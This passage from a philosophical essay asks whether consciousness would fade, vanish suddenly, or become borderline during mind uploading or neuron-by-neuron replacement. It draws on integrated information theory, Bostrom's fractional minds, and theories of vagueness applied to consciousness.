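Their example concerns the vividness of a person's experience, H, which they imagine changing over time according to the equation

dH/dt = LH + H³ − H⁵.

L rises and falls with the number of active neurons in the brain. The H³ term means that vividness reinforces itself, and the H⁵ term stops it from growing forever. H stays constant wherever the right-hand side is zero, which happens at H = 0 and where

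H² = (1 ± √(1 + 4L)) / 2.

The plus sign gives a stable state with vivid experience. The minus sign matters only when L is between −0.25 and 0, where it gives a threshold. H returns to the vivid state if it is above the threshold and falls to zero if it is below.

| L | Threshold | Stable values of H |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 1.27 |
| 0 | none | 1.00 |
| −0.1 | 0.34 | 0.94 and 0 |
| −0.2 | 0.53 | 0.85 and 0 |
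| −0.25 | 0.71 | 0.71 (about to vanish) and 0 |
| −0.3 | none | 0 |

As L falls, the level of the vivid state falls and the threshold rises, until they meet at 0.71. If L falls any further, zero is the only state left. Two brains that differ by a single neuron could therefore settle at different levels, one at 0.71 and the other at zero.

The loss is also hard to reverse, because a system that has lost experience does not regain it until L rises above 0. Suppose an engineer trims an upload in a series of edits that each lower L by 0.01, and experience disappears when L reaches −0.26. Undoing only the last edit would not restore it. The engineer would also have to undo the 26 edits before it, which had seemed harmless.

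Mogensen, who defends sudden loss on different grounds, is not persuaded. He points out that Sebastián and Martínez give no positive reason to think that vividness obeys an equation of this kind, and say only that we shouldn't assume it doesn't. The complaint is fair, but they don't need a positive reason to challenge Chalmers's claim that sudden loss would require strange laws. A single well-behaved equation is enough to cast doubt on that claim, though not to make sudden loss likely.

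Mogensen also observes that H still passes through every value between 0.71 and 0 as it falls, and that the equation does not determine whether the fall is fast or slow in ordinary terms. It could be very slow. Suppose that replacing all 86 billion neurons would lower L evenly from 1 to −1, so that each replacement lowers it by about 2 × 10⁻¹¹. If the surgeons stopped at the first neuron that took L below −0.25, H would linger near 0.71 and take more than 300,000 of the equation's time units to collapse. If a unit is a millisecond, that is over five minutes. If it is a tenth of a second, that is about nine hours, during which the patient would be just like Joe. The surgeons could shorten this period by replacing more neurons, but they could not eliminate it.

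The equation also produces a case like Joe's before the tipping point, because vividness has already dropped by 44 per cent, from 1.27 to 0.71, by the time the vivid state disappears. A different equation could keep vividness almost constant until then, but there would need to be a reason to prefer it.

Chalmers claimed that laws always make one magnitude depend continuously on another, and Mogensen thinks the example doesn't refute this. The abrupt change is in which values of H are stable, and stability is arguably not a magnitude. A defender could reply that a person is conscious only while some quantity rests at a stable value. But that quantity can't be vividness, because a person whose experience has any vividness is conscious, even if that vividness is about to change.

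It is also unclear what L could be in Chalmers's thought experiment. Replacing neurons with chips changes neither the number of active components nor the pattern of activity, so L would have to track something that falls as living tissue disappears but does not affect what any component does. The self-reinforcing process that H describes would also have to have no effect on the neurons' signals. If it did affect them, its collapse would change the patient's behaviour, and the chips would not have preserved the brain's organization. A biological theorist could believe in such a process, but nobody has identified one.

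A tipping point is much more plausible when function changes too. Klatzmann, Froudist-Walsh and colleagues (2025), in *A dynamic bifurcation mechanism explains cortex-wide neural correlates of conscious access*, use a bifurcation to explain what happens in the cortex when someone becomes aware of a stimulus. If consciousness in brains depends on activity that becomes self-sustaining at such a bifurcation, an inaccurate upload might never reach the conscious state, and an accurate one might lose it after too much trimming. Sebastián and Martínez's model is therefore more useful as a warning about careless copying and editing than as a reply to Chalmers about perfect replacement.

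### Integrated information theory

Consciousness could also end suddenly because a great deal changes at once. Scan-and-copy uploading replaces all of a mind's hardware in one step, and according to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on the hardware. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi created this theory, which identifies an experience with a structure of causes and effects inside a physical system, regardless of what the system does for anyone outside it.

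Tononi and Koch (2015) illustrate the idea with three connected logic gates, A, B and C. Gate C comes on if exactly one of the other two was on a moment earlier, so if C is off now, A and B must have been both on or both off. Gate B comes on only if A and C were both on, so if C is off now, B will be off next. The present state of C therefore rules out some of the system's possible past and future states. To measure how far the three gates form a single unit, a theorist cuts the connections at the system's weakest point and calculates how much of this structure is lost. The result, called integrated information or Φ (phi), is 1.92 for these gates. If a cut makes no difference, Φ is zero and, according to the theory, the system is not conscious.

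When several systems share parts, only the one with the highest Φ is conscious. Two people in conversation form a larger system with some Φ of its own, but each brain has far more, so there are two minds and no third mind made up of both.

A system's behaviour is a poor guide to its Φ. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) describes three small circuits that count coins in the same way but have different causal structures, and so would differ in what, if anything, they experience. Tononi and Koch give the more extreme case of a feed-forward network, whose Φ is zero because signals pass from one layer to the next and never return. Yet for tasks with a time limit, engineers can in principle build a feed-forward network that approximates the behaviour of any network with loops. A big enough one could talk exactly like a person but, according to IIT, would feel nothing.

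An accurate upload's software would include the brain's loops, but according to integrated information theory this isn't enough, because a loop in the software need not be a loop in the machine. *Only what exists can cause* (2022) compares a system of four logic gates with a simple computer of 117 gates that simulates it perfectly. The four gates form one unit with positive Φ, while the computer as a whole has a Φ of zero. Some of the computer's parts, such as the clock and the memory registers, have a little Φ, but the structures in those parts would be the same whatever system it was simulating. Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024) work out this example in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* and conclude that a computer could possibly simulate every neuron in a person's brain without having the person's experience.

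Nobody can calculate Φ for a real brain or a real computer, so Tononi and Koch say only that they "suspect" a large computer would break up into many tiny systems with very low Φ. Their reason is that each transistor connects directly to only a few others. They compare a simulated brain to a simulated star, which does not bend space around the machine that runs it. Strictly, then, the theory implies that an ordinary computer running an upload contains a vast number of minute experiences, none of which would be the experience of the person who uploaded.

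### Changing the machine

Nothing in the theory requires living cells. According to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), a silicon brain whose causal structure was very similar to a natural one would be conscious in the same sense as we are. Tononi and Koch likewise see no reason why neuromorphic hardware, in which physical components are connected in the way neurons are, could not come close to human consciousness. So the theory may be compatible with the first part of Chalmers's argument, in which each chip takes over one neuron's physical connections. The disagreement begins when one processor does the work of many neurons. (Even a one-to-one replacement could fail if the circuits inside each chip had a higher Φ than the network of chips, since only the highest value counts.)

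If the theory is correct, the most important decision about an upload is which machine to run it on. A woman's upload might live for ten years on neuromorphic hardware before the company that hosts her moves her to an ordinary data centre to save money. Afterwards she would have the same memories and opinions, and would report that the transfer went smoothly, but she would no longer be conscious. This would be a clear one-step loss, and the company's records would show when it happened. The example is very close to McCluskey's Case A, since anyone who accepted the theory could identify the step in advance.

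Optimising an upload would be risky even on the right machine. Tononi and Koch distinguish silent neurons from neurons that cannot fire. In their theory, a silent neuron still contributes to experience, because it could have fired and its silence rules out some possible pasts and futures. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a classification of objections to digital consciousness, also stresses that inactive elements count in this theory. An engineer who removed ten thousand artificial neurons that had not fired all day would therefore change what the upload felt, even if every signal in it stayed the same.

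Some small changes would have large effects. About 200 million fibres connect the two halves of the brain, and Tononi and Koch ask what would happen if these fibres gradually became less effective. The Φ of the whole brain would decline until, after some minimal further change, it fell below the Φ of each half. At that moment one mind would become two. If each half had a Φ of 40, for instance, a fall in the whole brain's Φ from 40.1 to 39.9 would be enough, because the whole brain would no longer have the highest value.

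They also describe the reverse case, in which a device connects two people's brains ever more tightly. Eventually the Φ of the pair would exceed that of either brain, and a single new mind would replace the two original ones. Uploads could find it easy and profitable to link themselves this way. If their hardware could support consciousness at all, a slight increase in bandwidth might then end each one's existence as a separate subject, even though experience would continue.

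### Shanahan's challenge

Murray Shanahan, a professor at Imperial College London, argues in *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* that such a theory need not predict a sudden loss of consciousness when surgeons replace neurons one by one. He changes Chalmers's procedure so that it removes the brain's physical loops. Tiny devices send each neuron's incoming signals to an external computer, which simulates the neuron and sends back its output. When two connected neurons have both moved to the computer, the connection between them moves too. As more neurons move, Φ should fall gradually until it is negligible. Shanahan therefore thinks that Tononi and Koch are committed to consciousness fading gradually.

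He is probably right about the overall trend, but the rule that only the highest Φ counts allows sudden jumps. If the surgeons began by replacing the neurons that link the two halves of the brain, they could split the patient's mind in two while most of the tissue was still alive. In a simulation that Tononi and Koch report, random noise gradually weakens the connections among a group of model brain areas. Φ falls from 10.56 to 3.22, and then the group breaks into five separate systems with a Φ of 0.19 each. For neuron replacement, the theory would probably predict fading with a few abrupt reorganisations, whose timing would depend on which neurons were replaced first.

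Shanahan thinks that the theory is wrong about the fully simulated patient. He imagines that surgeons can switch a man from his neurons to the simulation and back. They offer him $10,000 to let them torture him while the simulation is running, and promise to erase the memory before they switch him back. If the theory is true, he can safely accept, because nobody will be in pain. Shanahan doubts that even the theory's most committed supporter would accept. He may be right, but a refusal would prove very little, because someone who was 95 per cent sure of the theory would still be accepting a one-in-twenty chance of real torture.

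Shanahan's argument about self-knowledge is stronger. Tononi and Koch start from the claim that a person's own consciousness is the one thing they can be absolutely certain of. But people don't become certain of it by measuring their Φ. They say they are conscious because of what their neurons are doing, and the simulated neurons are doing the same thing. Shanahan finds it hard to see why the biological Tononi has any more right to his certainty than his simulated twin does.

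*Only what exists can cause* claims that only a unified system with its own Φ can truly cause anything. A supporter could use this claim to answer the charge that the two men have the same grounds for what they say. On this view, a conscious man's experience causes him to say "I am conscious", while the same words from a computer come from many separate transistors, with no single cause. But the two men would still say the same things under any questioning, so neither could use this difference to convince anyone else.

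### The objection from simple circuits

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson raised the best-known objection to the theory. In *Giulio Tononi and Me*, he says the theory implies that a large enough version of a simple circuit for correcting data errors would be far more conscious than any human. The circuit would not see, think or want anything, and its Φ would be high only because its parts depend on one another in the right way.

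In a 14-page reply that Aaronson published, Tononi accepts the implication and adds that even a large flat grid of simple logic gates would be conscious. He suggests that Aaronson stare at a blank wall. Someone doing this accomplishes very little but still experiences a wide, continuous space, and Tononi thinks grid-like circuits in the visual areas of the brain produce this experience. On this view, our intuition that a grid can't be conscious comes from confusing consciousness with intelligence.

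Tononi and Koch defend such extrapolations by comparing them to black holes, which physicists predicted from general relativity long before anyone observed one. They plan to test the theory on people who are awake, asleep or under anaesthesia, and then to trust what it implies about machines. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) similarly argues that the outcome of the dispute with functionalism will depend on which theory better explains human consciousness.

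Experiments on people rarely separate the two theories. When a patient goes under anaesthesia, both the causal structure and the functional organization of her brain change, so a functionalist also expects her consciousness to change. Separating the theories would require comparing two systems with the same organization but different hardware, which no patient provides. By contrast, general relativity had no serious rival that made the same predictions about everything except black holes. Successful predictions about patients would justify taking the theory seriously, but would not by themselves justify confidence that a data centre full of uploads was unconscious.

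Functionalists have also made their own view more demanding. Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, agree that matching inputs and outputs is not enough, since a giant lookup table could do that. They also require the distinctions between a conscious system's inner states to be real and to have effects within the system, rather than being labels chosen by an observer. They propose to compare systems by intervening on their inner parts and recording the effects. Suppose someone changes the number in a computer's memory that stands for the voltage of one simulated neuron. If the numbers for all of its neighbours then change as the neighbours' voltages would in a living brain, and this holds for every intervention that matters, the computer may have the brain's organization in its own right. Kanai and Ma do not claim that any present computer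 meets their standard.

They conclude that anyone who denies consciousness to such a system has to name the structure it is missing. Supporters of integrated information theory can do this, because they hold that the computer's physical parts don't form a unified whole. But they still need to explain why unity among transistors should matter when every simulated neuron responds to every other in the right way. Aaronson's objection makes this harder, since a large and useless grid can have the kind of unity they have in mind.

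### A missing ingredient

Other theories would make a different design decision critical. Kanai and Ma acknowledge that a digital simulation may fail if consciousness depends on electromagnetic fields, quantum processes or metabolism. An upload that lacked whichever of these was necessary would lack consciousness from the start, however good the rest of the copy was. If a company used the same design for a million customers, all of them would lose their consciousness because of one design decision.

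An ingredient can be missing in two ways. The designers might leave it out of the model, perhaps because they think it has no effect on behaviour. Or they might model it in full and still not have it, because a description of something does not do what the thing itself does. For example, neurons produce weak electromagnetic fields when they fire, and some theorists believe that experience belongs to the field. A program can calculate that field to ten decimal places, but the only field present will be the one the computer's circuits produce, which will have a completely different shape. Adding detail to the model would fix the first kind of omission, but only different hardware would fix the second.

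*Life as Plasmas* (2026) names an ingredient of the second kind. The paper agrees with integrated information theory that an exact brain simulation on digital hardware would have a Φ close to zero, but adds the requirement that a conscious system be physically precarious, meaning that it will decay unless it keeps working to hold itself together. A living brain meets this condition because its cells die within minutes without oxygen. A program could include simulated cells that die without simulated oxygen, but their deaths would not put the machine in danger.

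It is much easier to list possible ingredients of consciousness than to show that any of them is essential. Experience seems to stop in dreamless sleep, under anaesthesia and in some states of deep meditation, but the brain's electromagnetic activity doesn't stop entirely. *Cessation states* (Percy, Gómez-Emilsson and Fakhri, 2024) tries to answer this problem for field theories. A field alone can't be sufficient, so a defender has to specify which kind of field is. Engineers who wanted to include a field in their uploads would not yet know which kind to build. Theories based on neural activity face the same problem, since some of that activity persists too.

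A single design decision need not cause a sudden loss of consciousness when neurons are replaced one by one. Scan-and-copy uploading removes the brain's whole field at once, while gradual replacement weakens it slightly at each step. If experience depends on that field, whether experience fades or ends abruptly during gradual replacement would depend on how it is related to the field's strength. It could end abruptly if, for example, there were a tipping point like the one in Sebastián and Martínez's equation.

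Tests might not reveal a serious omission. If the missing ingredient affects how neurons fire, an upload without it should at first behave oddly, with slow reactions or a flat mood. But the engineers would treat this as a fault and adjust the simulated connections to compensate. That would remove the only sign that the ingredient was missing, and the upload would pass its tests.

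## The view that consciousness fades or has no exact last step

Many people who doubt that silicon can support consciousness also find it hard to believe that replacing one neuron among 86 billion could end it. They can instead hold that experience weakens by degrees, so that the patient feels slightly less after each replacement. Or they can hold that consciousness has no exact boundary, so that at some stages in the middle it is neither definitely true nor definitely false that the patient is conscious.

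The claim that consciousness fades and the claim that it has no exact last step are easy to confuse, but either could be true without the other. A lamp on a dimmer switch gives less and less light, but it is definitely on as long as it gives any. A half-demolished cottage is a borderline case of a house, but the half still standing has not faded. The patient in the middle of the series has a faint experience if consciousness is like the lamp, but if it is like the cottage, there may be no fact about whether he has any experience.

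### Fading experience

Joe, Chalmers's half-replaced patient, sees pink where he used to see red and doesn't notice. In a 1992 passage that Bostrom (2006) quotes in *Quantity of experience*, John Searle described a patient who does notice. As silicon replaces more of this patient's brain, his conscious experience shrinks but his behaviour stays the same. His doctors hold up something red and ask what he sees. He wants to cry out that he is going blind, but he hears his own voice say "I see a red object in front of me" and can't stop it.

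Searle's patient, unlike Joe, is right about his experience. But his horror is a new thought, and Chalmers objects that no process in the brain could produce it. This objection seems decisive unless swapping materials can create thoughts as well as destroy experiences.

Bostrom proposes a kind of fading that the patient could not notice, because the quantity of an experience falls while its quality stays the same. He starts with two identical brains in the same state of severe pain and argues that they contain two pains, not one. If they contained only one, copying a brain in severe pain would add no suffering. Nor could anyone ever cause new pain if the universe is infinite, as he thinks quite likely, because every possible brain state would already exist somewhere.

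If two brains can contain twice as much of a pain as one, perhaps a single system can contain less than one brain's worth. Bostrom, who assumes that running the right program is enough for consciousness, imagines running a conscious program on a computer with unreliable parts. An ordinary AND gate outputs 1 if both its inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. Bostrom's gate gives the correct output with a probability of 99 per cent. A thousand operations in a row would all come out right only about once in 23,000 attempts, but when they did, the computer would pass through the same states as a reliable one.

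Bostrom then imagines a series of computers whose gates are less and less reliable, until their outputs are pure chance. By luck, they all go through the same states. The first computer really runs the program, while the last produces random states that happen to match it. Bostrom finds it implausible that all the experience vanishes at one exact level of reliability. The experience doesn't lose its colours before its sounds either, since every part of the computer is equally unreliable. He concludes that a computer in the middle might have, for example, 0.85 of a mind, whose experiences feel just like those of a whole one. He says that 0.3 units of pain can feel the same as one unit and still be less pain, in the same sense that one person's pain is less than the same pain in two people.

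If Joe's experience faded like this, he would see the same red as Dave and would not be mistaken about it. Mogensen objects that Bostrom still has to explain how the series ends. If a fall in quantity never changes the quality, Robot is conscious too. If the quality lasts until the final replacement and then disappears, consciousness is still lost suddenly. The second possibility seems less troubling than Mogensen suggests. If each replacement removed an equal share of the experience, the last one would remove only the remaining 86-billionth, no more than any other.

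A more serious problem is that nothing in the replacement series corresponds to the failing gates. The chips are as reliable as the neurons, so on Bostrom's assumption about programs, Robot has a whole mind. A biological theorist who wants to use the idea of fractional minds has to explain why the quantity of experience should depend on the quantity of living tissue. Bostrom claims only to have weakened one argument for Chalmers's principle, and he thinks the principle may be plausible on other grounds. His proposal applies more directly to how an upload is run, because a company that used cheap, error-prone hardware might be running slightly less than one whole mind even if no errors happened to occur.

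Philosophers also disagree about whether consciousness itself comes in degrees, as loudness and brightness do. The blog post *4. The Negative Semantic Argument* gives the usual case against degrees. The argument is that a patient may be only partly awake as the anaesthetic takes effect, but it is definitely like something to be partly awake, so talk of partial phenomenal consciousness makes no sense. In *Degrees of Consciousness*, Andrew Lee (2023) argues that the most prominent objections to degrees fail. He analyses what it would take for a property that comes in degrees to count as degrees of consciousness, and applies the analysis to various theories. He concludes that whether consciousness comes in degrees depends on which theory is correct, but that most theories imply it does. In *The Gradability of 'Conscious'*, Lee and Mankowitz also argue that it makes sense to ask whether some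 creatures are more conscious than others.

Lee's question matters because a drop in vividness isn't necessarily a drop in consciousness. Someone who leaves a rock concert for a library has much quieter experiences, but isn't less conscious in any way that should worry them. So people who fear that uploading would make consciousness fade need to specify which quantity they expect to shrink. A supporter of integrated information theory might choose Φ, while someone who thinks consciousness consists in sharing information across the brain might choose how widely the brain shares information.

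### The paradox of the heap

Philosophers usually approach borderline cases through the paradox of the heap, or sorites paradox. It relies on the claim that removing one grain from a heap always leaves a heap. This implies that a single grain is a heap, so most philosophers reject the claim, but they disagree about what is wrong with it.

Epistemicists, such as Timothy Williamson, think there is an exact number of grains at which a heap stops being a heap, and that we are uncertain about borderline piles only because we don't know what that number is.

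Supervaluationists think that our use of the word "heap" leaves several limits equally acceptable. If we could set the minimum anywhere from 101 grains to 200, a pile of 300 grains is definitely a heap, because it is a heap wherever we set the minimum. A pile of 150 grains is a heap on 50 of the 100 acceptable limits, so the statement that it is a heap is neither true nor false. Some philosophers would add that the statement is true to degree 0.5.

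The statement "150 grains make a heap but 149 do not" is correct on only one of the 100 limits, so it isn't true. The same goes for every other pair of neighbouring piles, so nobody can truthfully name a grain whose removal ends the heap. But wherever we draw the line, there is some grain whose removal ends the heap. Supervaluationism's awkward consequence is that "some grain's removal ends the heap" is true, although this isn't true of any particular grain.

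If "conscious" is vague in the way "heap" is, a series of neuron replacements could start with a definitely conscious man and end with a definitely unconscious machine, even though nobody could truthfully say which replacement made the difference.

### Whether consciousness can be borderline

In *Borderline consciousness* (2023), Schwitzgebel argues that there must be borderline cases of consciousness because the alternatives are worse. If there are none, he reasons, then either nothing is conscious, everything is conscious, or there is a sharp line between conscious and nonconscious systems. That line might fall between two nearly identical species of toad or, if humans are the only conscious animals, somewhere in our ancestry, perhaps between *Homo habilis* and *Homo erectus*.

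Panpsychists, who believe that everything is conscious, still have to say which combinations of things are conscious. If each electron is conscious, Schwitzgebel asks, is every pair of electrons also a conscious system? If every combination of particles counts, however scattered, then each particle in a person's body belongs to something like 10 to the power of 10⁷⁹ conscious systems. Most panpsychists would prefer to say that only some combinations count, but then they need a boundary. People who think that nothing is conscious face a similar problem. They still need a word for what a person in pain has and a stone lacks, and that word will have either sharp or vague limits.

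Schwitzgebel objects to a sharp line mainly because most scientific theories base consciousness on something that comes in degrees. According to global workspace theories, for example, information becomes conscious when the brain makes it widely available to processes such as memory, speech and planning. Even jellyfish and snails use nerve signals to coordinate their whole bodies, and these theories don't specify exactly how much sharing consciousness requires.

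A defender of the sharp line could reply that gradual causes often have abrupt effects, as when cooling water freezes. Schwitzgebel points out that water takes time to freeze, so freezing too has intermediate states. He adds that many of water's properties change together when it freezes. If consciousness always arrived like that, we should expect memory, attention and self-knowledge to change abruptly with it, and he thinks the evidence is against this. If consciousness could instead jump while everything else about the creature hardly changed, it would make almost no difference to what the creature did.

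The line would be less dramatic if the first conscious creatures had only a tiny amount of consciousness. Schwitzgebel calls this the Luminous Penny View, because having one penny is almost the same as having no money, but not quite. One might imagine a visual field that shrinks to a grey dot and then disappears. But it is hard to find an animal with only the dot. Lizards have complex vision, so if they see anything consciously, they presumably see much more than that. Ants and snails also sense too much to fit this view. Anyone who keeps looking for simpler candidates ends up close to panpsychism. The replacement series raises the same difficulty, since a patient left with one speck of experience would still be able to sort basketball uniforms by shade.

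The strongest resistance to the idea of borderline consciousness comes from trying to imagine it. We can imagine that a snail feels something or that it feels nothing, but anything in between already seems to be feeling something. Schwitzgebel finds this thought tempting but thinks that no borderline case could ever pass this test, because imagining what a state is like means imagining a state that is definitely like something. He compares this reasoning to looking through a filter that shows only definitely bald people and concluding that nobody is borderline bald.

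Borderline consciousness also differs from a definite experience with indefinite content. Someone who pictures a speckled hen may not picture any particular number of speckles, but they are definitely picturing a hen. A confused state just after waking may be like this too, so it is a poor example of borderline consciousness.

Michael Antony argued in *Are our concepts conscious state and conscious creature vague?* (2008) that we can't conceive of borderline cases of consciousness as a vague concept requires. Jonathan Simon develops a related argument in *Vagueness and Zombies*. He accepts that experience can be more or less intense, but denies that it can ever be vague whether a creature has any.

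Simon's first premise is that every borderline case has a description that shows a competent speaker why it is borderline. For example, "five foot ten" shows why a man is a borderline case of "tall" among ordinary European men. Simon's second premise is that zombies are conceivable, so no physical description allows us to deduce that a creature is conscious. Nor can a physical description show that a creature is borderline conscious, because that would let us deduce that it isn't definitely a zombie. This applies to half-silicon brains, fish and slugs, however detailed the description.

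According to Simon, descriptions of experience don't help either. A man might listen to quieter and quieter sounds until he can't tell whether he is hearing anything, but there could still be an exact point at which he stops hearing them. But Simon allows that if matter has a hidden inner nature that explains consciousness, as some philosophers believe, new concepts of that nature might one day let us describe a borderline case.

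Schwitzgebel replies that even if Simon is right about our concepts, those concepts may simply be inadequate. People in 1500 might have expected gold to shade into lead and life to have a sharp boundary, when the reverse is closer to the truth, yet they could still talk about gold and living things. Geoffrey Hall offers another reply, which a reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews summarises: vagueness in consciousness might carry over to our knowledge of it, so that we could not definitely know about any borderline case. The reviewer adds that if imagining an experience from the inside means having something like it, then trying to imagine a borderline experience would itself be only borderline conscious.

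These replies weaken the step from "we can't describe a borderline case" to "there are none", but they don't refute Simon's premise that a borderline case must have a revealing description. That premise won't convince anyone who thinks scientists have to discover what consciousness is, because on that view understanding the word isn't enough to know where its borderline cases lie.

Michael Tye once held that consciousness is vague, as Schwitzgebel recalls in a blog post, *Michael Tye on Vagueness about Consciousness* (2021). In his 2021 book *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness*, Tye treats the question as a paradox. Consciousness must be vague if it depends on physical states that come in degrees, but it must be sharp because we can't conceive of a borderline case. His solution is that the basic particles of matter all have a simple, contentless kind of consciousness, which he calls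 consciousness*. Having it is never a matter of degree. A larger system acquires it from its particles only if they form representations that are ready to guide thought and action, as they do in a person but not in a rock. Tye compares this to a play, which may or may not be elegant as a whole even if every act is.

The reviewer doubts that this helps, because Tye admits that it can be vague whether particles form the right kind of representations. An exact line between the arrangements that acquire consciousness* and those that don't seems as arbitrary as the lines he rejects. The reviewer would rather accept that consciousness is vague, and suggests that our conviction that it isn't may resemble the old belief in a vital force that a thing either has or lacks. Once biologists gave up that belief, they could call viruses borderline alive.

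### An experience that neither fades nor stops at a named step

Mogensen uses borderline cases to escape Chalmers's choice between fading and sudden loss. He considers a biological theory on which an experience is a pattern of brain activity in the way that water is H₂O. A liquid that looked and tasted like water but had a different chemistry would not be water, and the same pattern in silicon would not be an experience. Mogensen also takes the pattern to be holistic. He cites the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene, who has found evidence that a conscious experience involves activity that binds neurons across the brain into one coherent representation. (Dehaene himself thinks that a computer simulation of this could be conscious.)

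When surgeons replace Dave's neurons, the chips continue this pattern of activity, and the replacement only makes it less clear that it is *brain* activity. Dave obviously has a brain if he has one chip among 86 billion neurons, and obviously doesn't if he has one neuron among 86 billion chips. Some mixtures in between are neither definitely brains nor definitely something else.

Mogensen compares the patient to a bronze statue of Aristotle whose admirers replace it with gold, one tiny piece at a time, without changing its shape. At some point it becomes indeterminate whether there is a bronze of Aristotle on the pedestal, but there is never a bronze of anybody else. In the same way, the patient never has an experience that differs from Dave's.

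| Part of the series | Does the patient have Dave's vivid experience? | Does he have a different experience? | Is he conscious? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost all neurons | Yes | No | Yes |
| A mixture | Indeterminate | No | Indeterminate |
| Almost all chips | No | No | No |

On this account the experience doesn't fade, because no patient sees pink uniforms or hears a muffled crowd. If truth comes in degrees, the statement "he has Dave's experience" becomes slightly less true with each replacement, but a half-true statement that he sees bright red doesn't mean he sees pink. We also can't name a step at which experience stops, because there is no neuron for which it is true that the patient had the experience before the surgeons replaced it and lacked it afterwards.

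Chalmers's objection to Joe also doesn't apply to Mogensen's version. There, Joe may insist that he is conscious when this is indeterminate, but he isn't definitely conscious, so he is no exception to the rule that conscious people judge their experience reasonably well. Robot makes a worse mistake of the same kind, which Chalmers was willing to accept. We also have no undisputed examples of borderline conscious people from which to learn how well they recognise their own condition.

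The argument requires consciousness to have borderline cases, which Chalmers and many other philosophers find counterintuitive. Mogensen replies that assuming it has none comes close to begging the question. What counts as brain activity is obviously vague, so anyone who thinks consciousness is brain activity already has a reason to think consciousness is vague too. This is a fair defence of biological theorists, but people who find it obvious that consciousness is sharp can treat the same connection as a reason to reject the biological theory.

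### The sentence in fading pencil

Epistemicists can't accept this reply as it stands. If every vague word has an exact hidden limit, replacing one particular neuron turns a brain into something else and ends Dave's vivid experience. Supervaluationists may also be uneasy, since they have to say that some replacement ends the experience, even though none in particular does. Mogensen therefore offers a second argument to show that a sudden end would not be as absurd as Chalmers thinks.

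He imagines writing "Teru is wearing brightly colored yellow socks" again and again in pencil, pressing more lightly each time, until he leaves no sentence on the paper. The writing gets fainter down the page, but the last sentence still describes socks as bright as those in the first.

Mogensen also distinguishes an experience from what it represents. Dave's experience of a yellow triangle on a jersey is presumably neither yellow nor triangular. As chips take over, the experience might deteriorate as the pencil marks do, while still representing the same bright jerseys. Eventually one more replacement would leave nothing to represent them. This account depends only on a general fact about how representations relate to what they represent, so it needs no strange law of nature and, unlike the tipping-point model, no invented equation.

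The patient would not notice the deterioration, because people find it hard to examine an experience apart from what it represents. Someone who tries to study her experience of a blue sky generally ends up studying the blue of the sky. If Joe's experience represents the same uniforms in the same colours as Dave's, Joe isn't making the bizarre mistake Chalmers described.

One weakness of the analogy is that we can see the handwriting getting fainter, whereas neither the patient nor anyone else can detect any change in him except by counting neurons. If his experience represents everything perfectly until the end, it isn't clear why having fewer neurons behind it should count as deterioration. An epistemicist could answer that the experience is getting closer to the limit at which the patient no longer has a brain. If experience has to be brain activity, that would explain why it ends there,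 but the answer gives no independent reason to think experience has to be brain activity.

### Replacing only the visual neurons

Both of Mogensen's arguments would be in doubt if the patient could lose one part of his experience and keep the rest. Suppose the surgeons replace every neuron that handles visual information and no others. A biological theorist might expect the patient to lose all his visual experience but still hear the crowd and feel his headache, since those experiences depend on his original neurons. Yet he would continue to praise the uniforms. He would be definitely conscious but wrong about an entire sense, which is the kind of case Chalmers finds incredible.

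Mogensen denies that this would happen. In his view, a pattern of activity in the hearing areas produces a conscious sound only as part of a larger pattern that unites information from across the brain. The patient sees and hears everything Dave does if that larger pattern still counts as brain activity, and experiences nothing if it doesn't. If it is indeterminate whether the larger pattern counts, it is also indeterminate whether the patient has any of these experiences.

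On this view, if visual neurons are a small enough share of the brain's neurons, a patient who has them replaced with chips still has a brain and still sees bright red. Silicon can therefore take part in seeing, which is a surprising result for a theory on which consciousness needs living tissue.

Ordinary blindness may seem to be a counterexample, because people who lose their sight through damage to the visual areas definitely go on hearing. Mogensen answers that their remaining neurons form a complete, entirely biological pattern that lacks visual information, whereas the pattern in the patient with chips includes visual information and is partly silicon. This answer is consistent but has a strange consequence. If the visual neurons are a large enough share of the brain that replacing them makes it indeterminate whether the patient is conscious, then switching off his visual chips would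 make him blind and definitely conscious again, because the remaining pattern would be wholly biological.

Mogensen has some reasons for holism. It would explain why everything a person experiences at one moment belongs to a single overall experience, and Chalmers accepts a version of it. The main scientific challenge comes from theories such as Victor Lamme's, on which activity in a small region at the back of the brain can be enough for visual experience. But such activity need not be available for the person to report, so these theories suggest that healthy people can have experiences they fail to recognise, which would contradict the premise Chalmers used against Joe.

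Mogensen concludes that Chalmers has a problem whether or not holism is true, although he admits that someone might reject holism for reasons that don't undermine the premise about introspection. Mogensen's way of avoiding Chalmers's argument also doesn't suit every biological theorist. Ned Block, probably the best known of them, favours a local theory much like Lamme's, so he has to accept that people like Joe are possible, and he already does.

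### Case A without a step

McCluskey's Case A assumes that if X is a single feature, it disappears at a single, identifiable step. In Mogensen's account, the patient begins with the whole of X and ends with none of it, and X never weakens or splits into parts, yet no particular replacement removes it. The account doesn't fit McCluskey's Case B either, because nobody could list the features that a patient partway through the replacements has lost.

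The term "definitely conscious" is probably vague too, in which case there is no exact first step after which the patient is no longer definitely conscious. Similarly, we can't name the grain whose removal turns a definite heap into a doubtful one, any more than we can name the grain whose removal ends the heap. Philosophers call this higher-order vagueness. Because of it, a patient who wanted to stop just before the doubtful cases would have no exact place to stop.

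If experience has to be brain activity, a patient who passes through the mixtures loses consciousness at no particular step. Scan-and-copy uploading skips the mixtures, so on the same theory it would be a clear instance of Case A, with consciousness lost in one step.

Functionalists can also face borderline cases when somebody edits an upload. Schwitzgebel gives the example of a global workspace that is definitely conscious at one size and definitely not conscious when it is 1,000 units smaller. If global workspace theory is right and there is no sudden change between these sizes, a workspace that is 360 or 742 units smaller might be a borderline case. An engineer who trimmed an upload's workspace one unit at a time to save computing power could stop at either size. A person waking from anaesthesia might pass through a borderline state in a few moments, but the upload would stay in one for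 as long as it ran at that size.

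## How consciousness is lost in sleep, anaesthesia and perception

Nobody has replaced a person's neurons one at a time, but people lose consciousness, or seem to, in sleep and under anaesthesia, and researchers have measured how quickly this happens. They have also studied sounds and images so faint that people notice them only some of the time. In those experiments the person stays conscious, and only their awareness of the sound or image comes and goes.

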